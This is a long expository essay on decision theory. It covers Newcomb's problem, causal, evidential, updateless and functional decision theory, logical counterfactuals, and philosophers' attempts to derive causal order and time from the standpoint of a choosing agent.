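# Choice as a factor of the world, and time defined from choice

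## The decision problems and terms behind the question

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among its options, given what it believes and values. In most decision problems, the agent chooses and then the results follow. But when somebody can predict the choice, or the world contains a copy or simulation of the agent, some facts seem to depend on the choice even though they were in place before the agent acted. It is then no longer obvious what "before" and "after" mean. From 2020 on, Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed a proposal that reverses the usual explanation by treating the agent's choice as one independent component of the world and counting whatever depends on it as later. Philosophers and AI researchers test such ideas on a small set of problems, of which Newcomb's problem raises the question of order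 most directly.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised what is now called Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to his colleagues in a 1969 essay (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008, *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*). An open box holds $1,000, and a closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the closed box alone or both boxes. A being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices has already put the million in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, or left the box empty if it predicted that the agent would take both. The agent knows all of this.

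Nozick returned to the problem in Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), a *Scientific American* column made up largely of Nozick's comments on readers' letters. Of the first 148 correspondents, 89 would take only the closed box and 37 would take both. The rest proposed to cheat or rejected the set-up as impossible.

Several of the letters concerned the order of events. Robert Heppe of Fairfax, Virginia, held that the situation has the same structure as one in which the human chooses first and openly, in which case nobody would hesitate to leave the $1,000 behind. Other readers said their choice would depend on when the being made its prediction. If it did so after they had begun to think about the problem, they would try to settle on the closed box. If it had done so earlier, they would take both boxes, since their thinking could no longer affect anything. Nozick wondered whether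 some conditions that always precede a decision might be among its effects. In MIRI's *Saving Time* (2021), Garrabrant also traces the main confusion to the order of events, because people want to place the decision before the boxes are filled, though physically it comes after. He suggests that a second, "logical" time may run alongside physical time.

### Evidential and causal decision theory

The two camps among Gardner's readers correspond to two theories. Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, describes the split as between a principle sensitive only to evidence and one sensitive to causes.

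An agent who follows evidential decision theory values each act by averaging its possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities given that the agent performs the act. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time, whichever way people choose. Taking the closed box alone is then worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, and taking both is worth 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $101,000, so the evidential agent takes only the closed box. If the predictor's accuracy is *p*, the closed box alone is worth 1,000,000*p* dollars and both boxes are worth 1,001,000 − 1,000,000*p*. The two are equal at *p* = 0.5005, which is barely better than chance. Many of the letter writers worked out this threshold.

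Under causal decision theory, the agent considers only what the act can cause, and an act today cannot change what is in the closed box. Let *q* be the agent's probability that the million is already there. The closed box alone is worth 1,000,000*q*, and both boxes are worth 1,000,000*q* + 1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever *q* is, so the predictor's accuracy does not affect the comparison. Nozick calls this the dominance argument, because one act does better than the other in every possible state of the boxes. He adds that people who take both boxes expect to leave with only $1,000 and still think it best to take both, so they are not trying to outwit the predictor.

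Nozick supports dominance with the example of a man who knows that either S or T is his father. S died in his thirties of a painful hereditary disease, and the gene that causes it also produces a tendency towards scholarly life. T did not carry the gene. The man must choose between graduate school and professional baseball, and he mildly prefers graduate school. Becoming an academic would be evidence that S is his father and that he will die young, so he chooses baseball. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild", because the man's choice of career cannot change who his father is, even though it can change his estimate.

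The story is less damaging to evidential decision theory than it looks. The man's liking for academic life is already evidence about the gene, and once he has taken it into account, his choice may tell him nothing more. An evidential agent could then go to graduate school. Still, anyone who takes only the closed box must explain why a prediction should matter to the choice when a gene should not. Nozick acknowledged that his own side had a burden too, writing that whoever offers a clear case as a parallel to a hard one must also explain why the hard one is less clear.

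### Partitions, screening off and causal graphs

Newcomb's problem has four possible worlds.

| The agent takes | The closed box is | The prediction is | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| both boxes | full | wrong | $1,001,000 |
| both boxes | empty | right | $1,000 |
| the closed box | full | right | $1,000,000 |
| the closed box | empty | wrong | $0 |

Each of the first three columns is a partition of these worlds, which means it divides them into non-overlapping parts. A partition is equivalent to a question with exactly one answer in each world. "Is the closed box full?" and "Is the prediction right?" each divide the four worlds into two pairs. The answers to any two of the three questions determine the answer to the third.

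Nozick printed two payoff tables for the problem, and they differ only in how they partition the states. If the columns are "full" and "empty", taking both boxes is better by $1,000 in each. If they are "right" and "wrong", neither choice dominates, since taking both loses $999,000 when the prediction is right and gains $1,001,000 when it is wrong. Many readers concluded that dominance reasoning is legitimate only when the states are probabilistically independent of the acts. Whether the box is full fails that test, though whether the prediction is right may well pass it. Nozick had formulated this rule in his original essay and then rejected it because of cases like the gene. Even without the rule, which argument looks compelling depends on which second question one treats as independent of the choice, and the list of four worlds does not settle that. In Garrabrant's later theory, such independent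 questions are the "factors" of the world.

X screens off Y from Z when someone who already knows X learns nothing more about Z from learning Y. The gene screens off the man's career from his early death, so a doctor who has read his genome learns nothing more about his risk of dying early from hearing that he enrolled in graduate school.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl built a theory of causation on relations of this kind. In a causal graph, each variable is a node, an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect, and no path of arrows leads back to its starting point. A variable's direct causes screen it off from everything except its effects. The usual graph for Newcomb's problem starts with the agent's brain state at the time of the prediction. Arrows run from the brain state to the choice and to the prediction, and from the prediction to the contents of the box. The contents and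 the choice together determine the payoff. To model an *intervention* on a variable, one deletes the arrows into it, sets its value directly, and leaves the rest of the graph unchanged.

An evidential agent treats the choice to take only the closed box as evidence about the brain state, and through it about the box, so with the 90% predictor the probability of the million rises to 0.9. A causal agent treats the choice as an intervention, which cuts the arrow from the brain state to the choice, so the probability stays at *q*. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, translates the standard analyses into this language in a chapter of his monograph *Timeless Decision Theory*.

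But nothing in the graph justifies drawing it that way. Its arrows run from earlier to later, and anyone who draws an arrow from the brain state to the choice, but none from the choice to the prediction, has already assumed that the choice cannot affect the prediction. The gene case has a graph of much the same shape, with the gene in place of the brain state. Treating the two cases differently requires information that these graphs leave out.

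### Transparent boxes, a lost coin toss and a similar reasoner

The AI researcher Gary Drescher, whose book *Good and Real* (2006) analyses Newcomb's problem, presents a version with transparent boxes in his talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* (2009). The predictor simulates the agent in a situation where the agent sees $1,000,000 in the large box, and fills the real box if and only if the simulated agent takes that box alone. Drescher maintains that an agent who sees that the large box is full should still leave the $1,000 in the small box.

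Here evidential and causal agents both disagree with Drescher and take the two boxes, as Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem* points out. The evidential agent can already see the million, so its choice gives it no evidence about whether the money is there, and $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. But an agent disposed to reason this way never sees a full box, because the simulation reveals its disposition and the box stays empty. The agent leaves with $1,000.

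Under this rule, the predictor considers only what the agent would do on seeing the million. Every possible disposition determines what that is, so an accurate prediction is always possible. If the predictor instead announced its prediction to the agent, an agent could resolve to do the opposite of whatever it heard, and then no announcement could be accurate.

Writers disagree about what it proves that two-boxers end up with less money. *On Functional Decision Theory* accepts that people who take one transparent box end up richer, but maintains that taking both is still rational. Drescher considers a comparison that favours this view, in which a perverse teacher gives points only for wrong answers on an exam. He replies that the exam-taker doesn't know about the grading, whereas the agent choosing boxes knows the rule and can take it into account.

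In Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), the agent can no longer gain anything by the time it chooses. Omega, the stock name for an honest and very reliable predictor, has tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, and Omega asks the agent for $100. If it had come up heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would pay on tails. The two will never meet again. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once the coin has come up tails, paying only loses $100. Causal and evidential agents both refuse, although LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that they would have seen the value of agreeing if asked in advance.

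A commenter on Nesov's post invented a counterpart to Omega, "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to exactly those agents who would refuse to pay Omega. Suppose the agent will meet No-mega with probability *p* and Omega otherwise. A policy of paying is then worth $4,950(1 − *p*) on average and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000*p*, so paying is better only if *p* is below about 0.33. The case for paying therefore depends on which predictors the agent expects, before the game, to face, which is easy to miss in Nesov's story because Omega is the only predictor in it.

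The last recurring problem, the prisoner's dilemma, needs no predictor. Two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect, without communicating. With Drescher's payoffs, each gets $99 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect; if only one defects, the defector gets $100 and the other player nothing. Each player cares only about her own winnings in this single round. Defecting earns a dollar more whatever the other does, so a causal agent defects. Drescher adds that the two players are equally competent reasoners and that each knows this about the other. A player who finds that cooperating is correct can therefore expect the other to find it too, just as a person who can add predicts another person's sum by doing the addition herself.

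The arithmetic is the same as in Newcomb's problem. A player receives $99 if the other cooperates, plus $1 for defecting, just as Newcomb's agent receives $1,000,000 if the box is full, plus $1,000 for taking both. If the players' choices match with probability *r*, an evidential agent cooperates whenever *r* exceeds about 0.505.

The open question is how similar two players must be before one may treat the other's move as following from her own. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) consider two robots with the same source code and the same experiences. They report the idea that an agent has full "logical control" over exact copies of itself, and that this control drops quickly as the copies become less exact, but they do not know how to make the idea work. Drescher also knew of no satisfactory treatment for imperfect reasoners.

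### Updateless choice

Wei Dai proposed a single answer to all these problems in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). An updateless agent chooses the policy that is best as judged before it observes anything, and then keeps to it, so it pays in the counterfactual mugging.

Dai pictures the world as a program that calls the agent's decision algorithm, S, as a subroutine. Every call to S with the same input returns the same output, so by choosing that output the agent chooses how the program runs at all of those calls. The counterfactual mugging has two of them (Dai swaps the sides of the coin; this report keeps Nesov's). On tails, Omega asks S to pay. On heads, Omega works out what S would have answered on tails. An agent that starts with $100 and pays when asked ends up with nothing on tails and $10,100 on heads, an average of $5,050. An agent that refuses keeps its $100 in both cases,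 so it averages $4,950 less, which matches Nesov's figure. After hearing "tails", the agent still counts the heads branch because its answer affects what happens there.

In Dai's original version the agent looks for the best output to the input at hand. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out a later version that scores whole policies. A policy *f* assigns an output to every possible input, and its value is

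EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, *E*) · U(*E*),

where the sum runs over the possible histories *E* of the world, M(*f*, *E*) is the probability of *E* if the agent implements *f*, and U(*E*) is how much the agent values *E*. The agent finds the best *f* once and afterwards only looks up its answers.

| Problem | Causal agent | Evidential agent | Updateless agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb, 90% accuracy | both boxes, $101,000 on average | closed box, $900,000 on average | closed box, $900,000 on average |
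| Transparent boxes, perfect predictor | both boxes, $1,000 | both boxes, $1,000 | large box when full, $1,000,000 |
| Counterfactual mugging | refuses, $0 on average | refuses, $0 on average | pays, $4,950 on average |
| Prisoner's dilemma with an exact copy | defects, $1 | cooperates, $99 | cooperates, $99 |

Updateless choice also matters where nobody runs a simulation. Demski and Garrabrant describe a game in which Alice draws a high or low card at random and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability that the card is high. The higher his probability, the more money Alice loses. Bob cannot see her, but he is good at working out how she thinks. If Alice draws a low card, she loses nothing by showing it. But if she always shows her low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, so she loses $1 whenever she draws a high card, an average of 50 cents per game. The updateless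 Alice hides her low card, because if she never shows a card, Bob stays at 50% and she loses only 25 cents each time.

Dai's picture also suggests a reply to Nozick's story of the gene. The gene does not call S, as a predictor who simulates the agent does, so the man can go to graduate school and still take only the closed box. This reply depends on Dai's picture, which is hard to apply because a physical description of the world does not identify which events are calls to S. Dai lists as unsolved the problem of translating preferences about the physical world into preferences about a program. Demski and Garrabrant raise a different worry, that the policy makes sense only if the earlier self could foresee every situation, while a realistic agent keeps thinking of possibilities it had not considered.

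### Embedded agents and logical counterfactuals

That worry belongs to what Demski and Garrabrant call embedded agency. An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about, so others in that world can predict, copy or simulate it. In their example, Alexei plays a video game from outside it. To him the game is a function from button presses to pictures on a screen, so he can ask what each press would lead to. Emmy, by contrast, plays real life. Her environment contains her, and her action is one more fact about it. She will take only one action, and it is unclear what it means for that action to be better than the ones she doesn't take.

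Dai's algorithm runs into this directly. To compare policies, the agent must estimate what the world would be like if S returned something else, but S is a fixed computation with only one output for a given input. A *logical counterfactual* is a claim about what would follow if a fixed computation had a different output. An example from Newcomb shows how odd this is. The predictor writes down a number, and the agent wins the million only if the number is prime. A believer in backward causation can say that the choice affects which number the predictor wrote, but nobody wants to say that it affects whether that number is prime. Yet a claim about what would happen if S gave a different answer is of the same uncomfortable kind.

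Dai left the matter to a "mathematical intuition" module that he did not specify. Demski and Garrabrant use the *five-and-ten problem* to show what can go wrong. An agent that knows its own source code and wants only money can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. If it becomes certain that it will take the $5, the probability of taking the $10 is zero, so calculating the expected value conditional on taking the $10 requires dividing by zero.

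An agent that works with proofs does no better. Suppose it searches for a proof that one bill leads to more money than the other, and takes the $10 unless it finds a proof in favour of the $5. Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0". If P has a proof, the agent will find it, given a long enough search, and take the $5. The first half of P is then true. The second half is also true, because the agent does not take the $10, and in logic a false condition implies anything. So if P has a proof, P is true, and the agent can prove this about itself. By Löb's theorem, if one can prove that a sentence is true if it has a proof, then one can prove the sentence. Hence P has a proof, and the agent takes the $5.

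A little uncertainty about its own action does not solve this problem. An agent that always turns left, and believes that only a cosmic ray striking its circuits could make it turn right, will expect turning right to go badly because it would then be malfunctioning. Forcing the agent to try each action occasionally at random lets it learn from experience what the actions lead to. This helps in many cases, but the agent learns the wrong lesson when others respond to its regular behavior. An agent applying for a job as a security guard might learn that one unpredictable theft has no bad consequences, but an employer who could read its source code would never hire it if it stole habitually.

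People outside the problem see at once that the agent should take the $10, which Demski and Garrabrant attribute to their position as outsiders. Anyone who can imagine different agents in the same situation has already divided the world into the agent and everything else, with a hole where the agent goes. They write that this division is "most of the work".

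## Philosophers who derived causal order from the act of choosing, 1929 to 2019

Demski and Garrabrant's division of the world into an agent and everything else has precedents in philosophy. Between 1929 and Garrabrant's proposal, several philosophers argued in journals that the difference between cause and effect depends on the standpoint of someone deciding what to do.

### Ramsey on the past

In his 1929 manuscript *General Propositions and Causality*, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey denied that the world contains causal necessity beyond its regularities. He described causal laws as sentences from which people proceed to actions and further claims, in a passage that Beebee (2015) uses as an epigraph in *Causation, projection, inference and agency*. Ramsey called this a "psychological analysis" of causal judgement. According to *Epilogue*, an essay on his pragmatism, he thought it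 was a mistake to look for a metaphysics of causation.

Ramsey drew the line between past and future from the same standpoint. For him, the past is what we can know about without knowing our present intentions. A woman deciding whether to post a letter can find out whether it rained yesterday before she decides, but not whether the letter will arrive on Friday. Her present action is what Ramsey called an ultimate contingency, meaning that she treats it as open and works out its consequences.

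Newcomb's problem is a hard case for Ramsey's test. The closed box is already full or empty, so it seems the agent could find out which by looking. But if the predictor never errs, anyone who knows the contents can infer what the agent will choose. The agent then cannot know the contents without being able to work out her own intention, so it is doubtful that the test places them in her past.

*The Direction of Causation* (2023), a paper on Ramsey's idea, says that a theory of causation has to explain both what distinguishes a cause from its effect and why effects almost never come first. Ramsey's approach deals with the distinction directly, but to explain the time order, his followers have to appeal to facts about deliberators, such as that they remember the past but not the future.

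### Causes as means for a free agent

Peter Menzies and Huw Price turned the idea into a definition in "Causation as a Secondary Quality" (1993). A causes a distinct event B if and only if a free agent could use A as an effective means to B. In terms of probability, A is an effective means to B when

P_A(B) > P_not-A(B),

where P_A(B) is the probability of B on the supposition that A comes about from scratch, through the agent's free act.

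Causation gets its direction from supposing that an agent freely brings about an event. Ordinary conditional probability has no such direction, because if rain makes a wet street more probable, a wet street also makes rain more probable. But if an agent could choose to make it rain, the street would get wet, whereas hosing down the street would not make rain more likely, so rain causes wet streets and not the reverse.

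Critics objected that the definition is circular, because "bringing about" is itself a causal notion. Menzies and Price answered by comparing causation to colour. One can define a red thing as one that looks red to normal observers in normal conditions, and a child can learn what "looks red" means from examples, without a theory of redness. Similarly, people know from experience what it is to achieve one thing by doing another. This is a good account of how people acquire the concept of a cause, but a less convincing account of what makes a causal claim true.

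Menzies and Price also faced the charge that their theory makes causation depend too much on humans. Friction between continental plates caused the San Francisco earthquake of 1989, and no agent could have produced that friction. They replied that this causal claim is true because the earthquake resembles other situations that people can manipulate, such as seismologists' simulations. But James Woodward, who discusses their theory in *Making Things Happen* (2003), pointed out that a simulation is a good guide only if it resembles the real earthquake in the causally relevant respects, and identifying those respects already requires causal knowledge.

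Woodward's own theory does not require an agent. X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y. An intervention sets the value of X, affects Y only through X, and is independent of Y's other causes. Humans need not be able to carry it out, so the theory also applies to causes such as earthquakes. The definition of an intervention mentions causes, but Woodward accepts this because he does not aim to explain causation in terms of anything else. Like Pearl's graphs, the theory therefore presupposes causal order, since one must already know the causal arrows to say what counts as an intervention on the choice.

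Woodward found the agency theory implausibly "subjective". Price (2014), in *Causation, Intervention and Agency*, replied that the theory is closer to Woodward's own than Woodward believed, but conceded that the version he and Menzies proposed lacked some elements that Woodward was right to stress.

The 1993 definition doesn't settle Newcomb's problem either. If a free act is independent of the agent's earlier brain state, the predictor can't foresee it, and taking only the closed box doesn't change the probability of getting the million. If the predictor is reliable even about free acts, taking only the closed box raises that probability, so the choice counts as a cause of the earlier prediction.

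### Whether a deliberator can predict her own choice

Some decision theorists started from a claim about belief and reached a result similar to the idea that an act comes about from scratch, which sounds like a claim about free will. They held that while an agent is deciding whether to do something, she assigns no probability to her doing it. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn defended this claim in 1977, and Isaac Levi later gave it the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction".

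Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, sets out what follows for causal graphs. An outside observer's graph gives each variable a probability conditional on its direct causes, which graph theorists call its parents. The probability of a whole course of events *v* is the product

p(*v*) = ∏ p(*a* | pa(*a*)),

with one factor for each variable, where *a* is the variable's value and pa(*a*) are the values of its parents. If the agent has no probabilities for her own acts, she has to leave out their factors. For each possible act *h*, she is left with a separate distribution over everything else, *w*:

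p_*h*(*w*) = ∏ p(*a* | pa(*a*)), taken only over the variables that are not acts.

A variable with parents must have a probability conditional on those parents. The agent's acts have no probabilities, so they have no parents in her model. This is equivalent to deleting the arrows into her acts, which is how Pearl represents an intervention.

Liu and Price (2019) explain in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* that a betting argument for the thesis holds if one measures degrees of belief, as Ramsey did, by the bets a person would accept. Suppose a diner values red wine $1 more than white. She should pay any price below $9 for a bet that pays $10 if she orders white, because she can order white and win. She should pay up to $10 for the same bet on red. Read as probabilities, these prices are 0.9 and 1.0, which add up to more than 1 even though the options exclude each other. The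 prices measure her incentives, not what she expects to order. Liu and Price add that the betting model can trivially be extended so that the thesis fails.

Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, quote and answer several objections to the thesis from the philosopher Alan Hájek. He argues that if it were true, a person's probabilities for her options would vanish when she began to deliberate and reappear when she finished, though standard Bayesian theory lets probabilities change only in response to evidence. Her probabilities for other events would vanish too. Hájek imagines choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, when his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he has no probability for going to Iraq, he can have none for her worrying. He also finds it odd that onlookers may predict his choice when he may not, since he usually has better evidence about it than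 they do.

Liu and Price reply that such gaps are common. In their example, Miss Marple is 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it, learns something new over lunch, and spends the afternoon thinking it over. Reporting her confidence as 75% that afternoon would be misleading, but no other number is available yet. The comparison is imperfect, because Marple has new evidence and a deliberator may have none.

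Liu and Price rely more on an argument from the philosopher Richard Moran. A person normally answers the question of whether she believes something by considering whether it is true, and the question of what she will do by considering what to do. They imagine a guest whose landlady asks whether he will have toast, and then whether he expects to order toast today. While he is still making up his mind, the second question just repeats the first. A phone he carries could predict his breakfasts, but it would not share responsibility for his decision.

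This defence narrows the thesis. Liu and Price allow the agent to hold a probability that records how far she has got in deciding, as in a model by the philosopher James Joyce, but not to treat her own choice as something to forecast from evidence while she is making it. Joyce agrees that "I am likely to do it, so I should" is always bad reasoning. Much of the dispute is therefore about what to call a "credence" or a "deliberation".

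Philosophers still disagree about the thesis. *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), a reply to Hájek, grants that some of the arguments for it fail but holds that he overlooked the best one. On the other side, *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) defends an agent who takes into account other people's predictions of his act, and even his own earlier expectations, though he may end up predicting himself wrongly or acting against his preferences. It compares such cases with the halting problem, the proof that no program can determine for every program whether that program will ever stop. Such paradoxes arise from assuming both that prediction is always possible and that the agent can always act against the prediction, so one of these assumptions must be given up.

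Even if the thesis is right, it does not by itself favour taking both boxes. An evidential agent needs the probability that the closed box is full if she takes it alone, but she can have that without assigning a probability to taking it alone. A choice with no parents in the causal graph can still have an arrow leading to the prediction. Spohn, who had been a two-boxer since 1976, came to think that the choice in Newcomb's problem has such an arrow.

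### Spohn's early decision

Spohn argues that causal decision theory, properly applied, recommends taking only the closed box in Newcomb's problem. He starts with the usual graph, which has arrows from the choice and the prediction to the payoff but no arrow between them. He observes that everyone would take one box if there were also an arrow from the choice to the prediction. Such an arrow looks like backward causation, which he calls absurd.

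He uses the toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983, to show what else it might mean. A scientist offers $10,000 to anyone who, by midnight, intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin causes a few hours of sickness and no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks the intention at midnight, and the reward does not depend on whether the person drinks. By noon the person has no reason left to drink, so it seems impossible to form the intention sincerely.

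Spohn separates the decision from the action. He defines a decision as the whole state of beliefs and desires that ends in an intention. If the person decides only at noon, the midnight scan has already happened and she should not drink. If she decides before midnight, her decision causes both the reading on the scanner and the drinking. It is then rational to decide to drink, since $10,000 outweighs some hours of sickness, and at noon she carries out that decision.

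Spohn holds that being decided includes refusing to reconsider. This is his reply to the objection that her early decision does not bind her because she is free to reconsider at noon. An observer may see a woman promise to marry and sincerely change her mind two weeks later, but someone who already plans to decide again has not yet decided.

Spohn then applies this to Newcomb's problem. Ellery Eells had suggested that some unknown factor influences both the agent's decision and the prediction. The agent should then take both boxes, because knowing her own decision screens off her action from the unknown factor. Spohn proposes instead that the decision itself is the common cause of the action and the prediction. The predictor responds to the agent's settled rationality, so an agent who decides on one box influences what the predictor does.

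He uses the same distinction to deal with genes.

| Case | Causal structure | Spohn's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking gene | a gene causes both the desire to smoke and cancer | smoke |
| Harmful desire | the desire to smoke causes both smoking and cancer | do not smoke |
| Newcomb, according to Eells | an unknown factor causes both the decision and the prediction | take both boxes |
| Newcomb, according to Spohn | the decision causes both the action and the prediction | take the closed box |

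This adds information missing from the graphs of Newcomb's problem and of Nozick's gene. A gene affects the decision, whereas on Spohn's account the predictor responds to the decision.

The argument depends on a technical last step. Ordinary decision graphs show actions but not decisions, so Spohn must remove the decision from his larger graph. The normal rule for removing a common cause is to connect its two effects with an arrow from the earlier to the later, which here would run from the prediction to the choice. But choices have no parents, so the agent would delete this arrow and, with the connection gone, take both boxes again. Spohn therefore stipulates that the arrow always runs from the action to the decision's other effects, even if they happened first. He argues that a decision may have side effects before or after the action, and that their timing doesn't affect the causal structure.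 The backward arrow represents only the common cause he removed.

Eells's argument still poses a problem because in Spohn's graph, too, an agent who knows her decision can learn nothing more about the prediction from her action. Spohn replies that her belief about which decision she is making plays no part in making it, so she has to leave it out when working out which act is best. In this reply, the thesis about deliberation and prediction supports one-boxing.

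Spohn acknowledges the weak point in his argument. In the usual story, the agent first hears of the boxes when she is standing in front of them, so her decision seems to come too late to influence the predictor. He suggests that she was committed to one box all along and discovers this by deliberating, much as people have long believed that there are no polar bears in Africa without ever considering it. That is plausible for a person with stable principles, but less so for someone really undecided. A later paper, *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, also favors taking one box, but replaces Spohn's decision graphs with causal models that include some non-causal knowledge.

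Spohn assumes from the start that causes precede their effects, so he does not derive time from choice either. He writes that anyone who is not trying to build a causal theory of time must assume this.

### Price's coin and crystal ball

Price lets the agent's standpoint determine what depends on what. He begins with an example about chance, in which God offers someone a bet on a fair coin that pays $100 for a correct bet on heads and $50 for tails. Heads is the better bet, worth $50 on average compared with $25 for tails. Then Satan, who has a crystal ball and tells the truth, reveals that when this person bets, the coin lands tails about 99% of the time. At that rate, a bet on heads is worth about $1 on average and a bet on tails about $49.50.

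David Lewis held that people should normally match their degrees of belief to the known chances, but not if they have direct evidence of the outcome, as from a crystal ball. By that standard the person should bet on tails. But Lewis was also a causal decision theorist, and Price creates a difficulty for him by adding the option not to bet. Satan's information is now about what happens *if* the person bets. Under Lewis's theory, outcomes can't be weighted by probabilities that depend on the act, so the person should use the 50% chance and bet on heads. Adding an option to turn down free money, which nobody would use, therefore changes the best bet from tails to heads. Lewis knew of such cases but set them aside, saying that he had no firm views about them.

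Price then changes the game to resemble Newcomb's problem. The closed box will hold $1,000,000 if a fair coin lands tails at midnight, and the crystal ball shows tails for 99% of those who take one box and heads for 99% of those who take both. If people should follow the evidence over the chances in the betting game, Price sees no good reason for them not to follow it over their causal beliefs here.

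Price's remedy extends a proposal by Ned Hall, who defines chance as an expert on what to believe given the evidence, so that chance and well-founded belief cannot differ. Price similarly says that B depends causally on A if and only if an expert agent, weighing whether to bring A about, would treat A as changing the probability of B. In Newcomb's problem, if the prediction remains correlated with the choice from the agent's own point of view, it depends causally on the choice, and even causal decision theory recommends taking one box. Price's definition still contains the phrase "bring about", so the old charge of circularity applies to it too.

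Two-boxers say that someone who takes one box and finds the million would have had $1,000 more by taking both. Price denies this, because on his understanding of dependence she would have found that box empty. He says that people can keep the ordinary notion of a cause if they admit that causal decision theory then fails in some strange cases. Either way, he thinks the rational choice is to take one box. Lewis called the dispute a standoff, and Price counts that against the two-boxers, because they need to explain why causes, as they understand them, should guide action at all.

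Price's analogy is weakest where the order of events matters most. Someone who bets on tails and wins would have won nothing by betting on heads, so nobody can tell her that she gave up a better result. In Newcomb's problem the money is already in place, so two-boxers can tell a one-boxer that she did give up a better result. Price acknowledges this difference, but his only answer to it is the new definition of dependence.

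Price denies that the definition has the absurd implication that people can rid themselves of a gene by not smoking. He argues that a smoker who knows her own inclinations, like the man in Nozick's story, learns nothing more about the gene from her choice, and that she is making a mistake about probability if she thinks she does. To distinguish this case from the one with the predictor, he proposes assigning people at random to follow evidential or causal decision theory and seeing whether the evidential group does better. It would not do better in the gene case, because random assignment breaks the link between the gene and the choice. Price expects it to end up richer in the predictor case. That is clearly right if the assignment happens before the boxes are filled, since the predictor can then take it into account. If the assignment happens afterwards, the evidential group does better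 only if the predictor could foresee it, as Satan could with his crystal ball.

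## Logical time and the loops it produces, 2009 to 2021

Spohn kept causes before their effects in clock time, and Price could depart from that order only by redefining dependence. The AI researchers who worked on updateless choice after 2009 came to the question from computer science, where one calculation comes before another if the second needs the first one's result. *Logical time* extends this idea to facts in general, ordering them by which computation or proof depends on which.

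Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* describes the world as a program, which already contains such an order that does not depend on dates. If a predictor ran the agent's algorithm last week and the agent runs it today, both use the algorithm's output, so both come after that output in this order.

### One node for every copy of a computation

Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares built this order into causal graphs and called the result functional decision theory. It adds a node for the output of the agent's decision function to the usual graph for Newcomb's problem, with arrows from that node to the choice and the prediction. The agent intervenes on this node instead of on the act. If the predictor works by running the same function, setting the node to "closed box" also fills the box. The agent then compares $1,000,000 for taking only the closed box with $1,000 for taking both,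 and takes only the closed box.

Levinstein and Soares apply the device to a prisoner's dilemma between twins in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. One function can run in many places, so an agent who imagines a different output has to imagine it everywhere the function runs. Levinstein and Soares call the twins' outputs "subjunctively interdependent". Neither twin physically influences the other, but each controls the output of an algorithm they both run.

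Spohn's graph has a similar shape, but the decision in it is a state of mind, which has to exist before the predictor can respond to it. He therefore had to suppose that the agent was committed to one box all along. Functional decision theory doesn't need that supposition, because the output of a function doesn't occur at any particular time. The difficulty with the theory is specifying which physical processes compute the function.

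The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) that there is no fact of the matter about whether a physical process implements a particular algorithm. He also argues that under functional decision theory, an arbitrarily small change to the world can alter which choice is rational. He says the theory does not recommend taking one box in most versions of Newcomb's problem, because a predictor who judges people by their faces or their past, for example, need not run anything like their decision function.

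The obvious standards of sameness do not work well. If two programs count as the same only when their texts match, adding a comment to one makes them different. Requiring the same output for every input avoids that problem, but a near-copy that differs on one irrelevant input then computes a different function, and the graph does not show how closely its output should follow the original's. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* makes this point with the examples of a brother and an almost exact copy, and doubts that there is an answer to whether changing one's own algorithm would change theirs. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that the theory also lacks an account of how to calculate under a mathematically false supposition, which is the problem of logical counterfactuals again.

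A defender can reply that Bayesians already accept some arbitrariness in an agent's starting probabilities, so the agent's own model could also determine which computations count as the same. That would make the theory usable, but two agents could then disagree about what comes before what, and nothing would show that either is wrong.

### A predictor weaker than the agent

A different difficulty arises when the agent can work out the prediction. Drescher devised a version of Newcomb's problem, *agent simulates predictor*, to show this. The predictor lacks the computing power to run the agent's program, so it reasons in general terms about how such an agent decides. The agent, however, can run the predictor's entire calculation.

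Suppose the agent is updateless in Dai's sense, so it does not update on observations, but it calculates what the closed box contains. It then treats the prediction as a mathematical fact with probability 1 whatever it does, so taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one. The predictor can foresee this without any simulation and leaves the closed box empty, whereas an agent too weak to do the calculation could have won the million.

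*Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles*, which develops an idea of the researcher Jessica Taylor, gives an exact version. One party has stronger axioms, those of standard set theory. The other has weaker axioms, those of ordinary arithmetic, but more computing power, because it can consult an idealised device that supplies truths no ordinary program could find. The first party can prove that the second's conclusions are true, but the second cannot prove this of the first. The agent looks for a proof that one of its acts leads to $1,001,000, then for a proof that one leads to $1,000,000, and so on down. It performs the first act for which it finds a proof.

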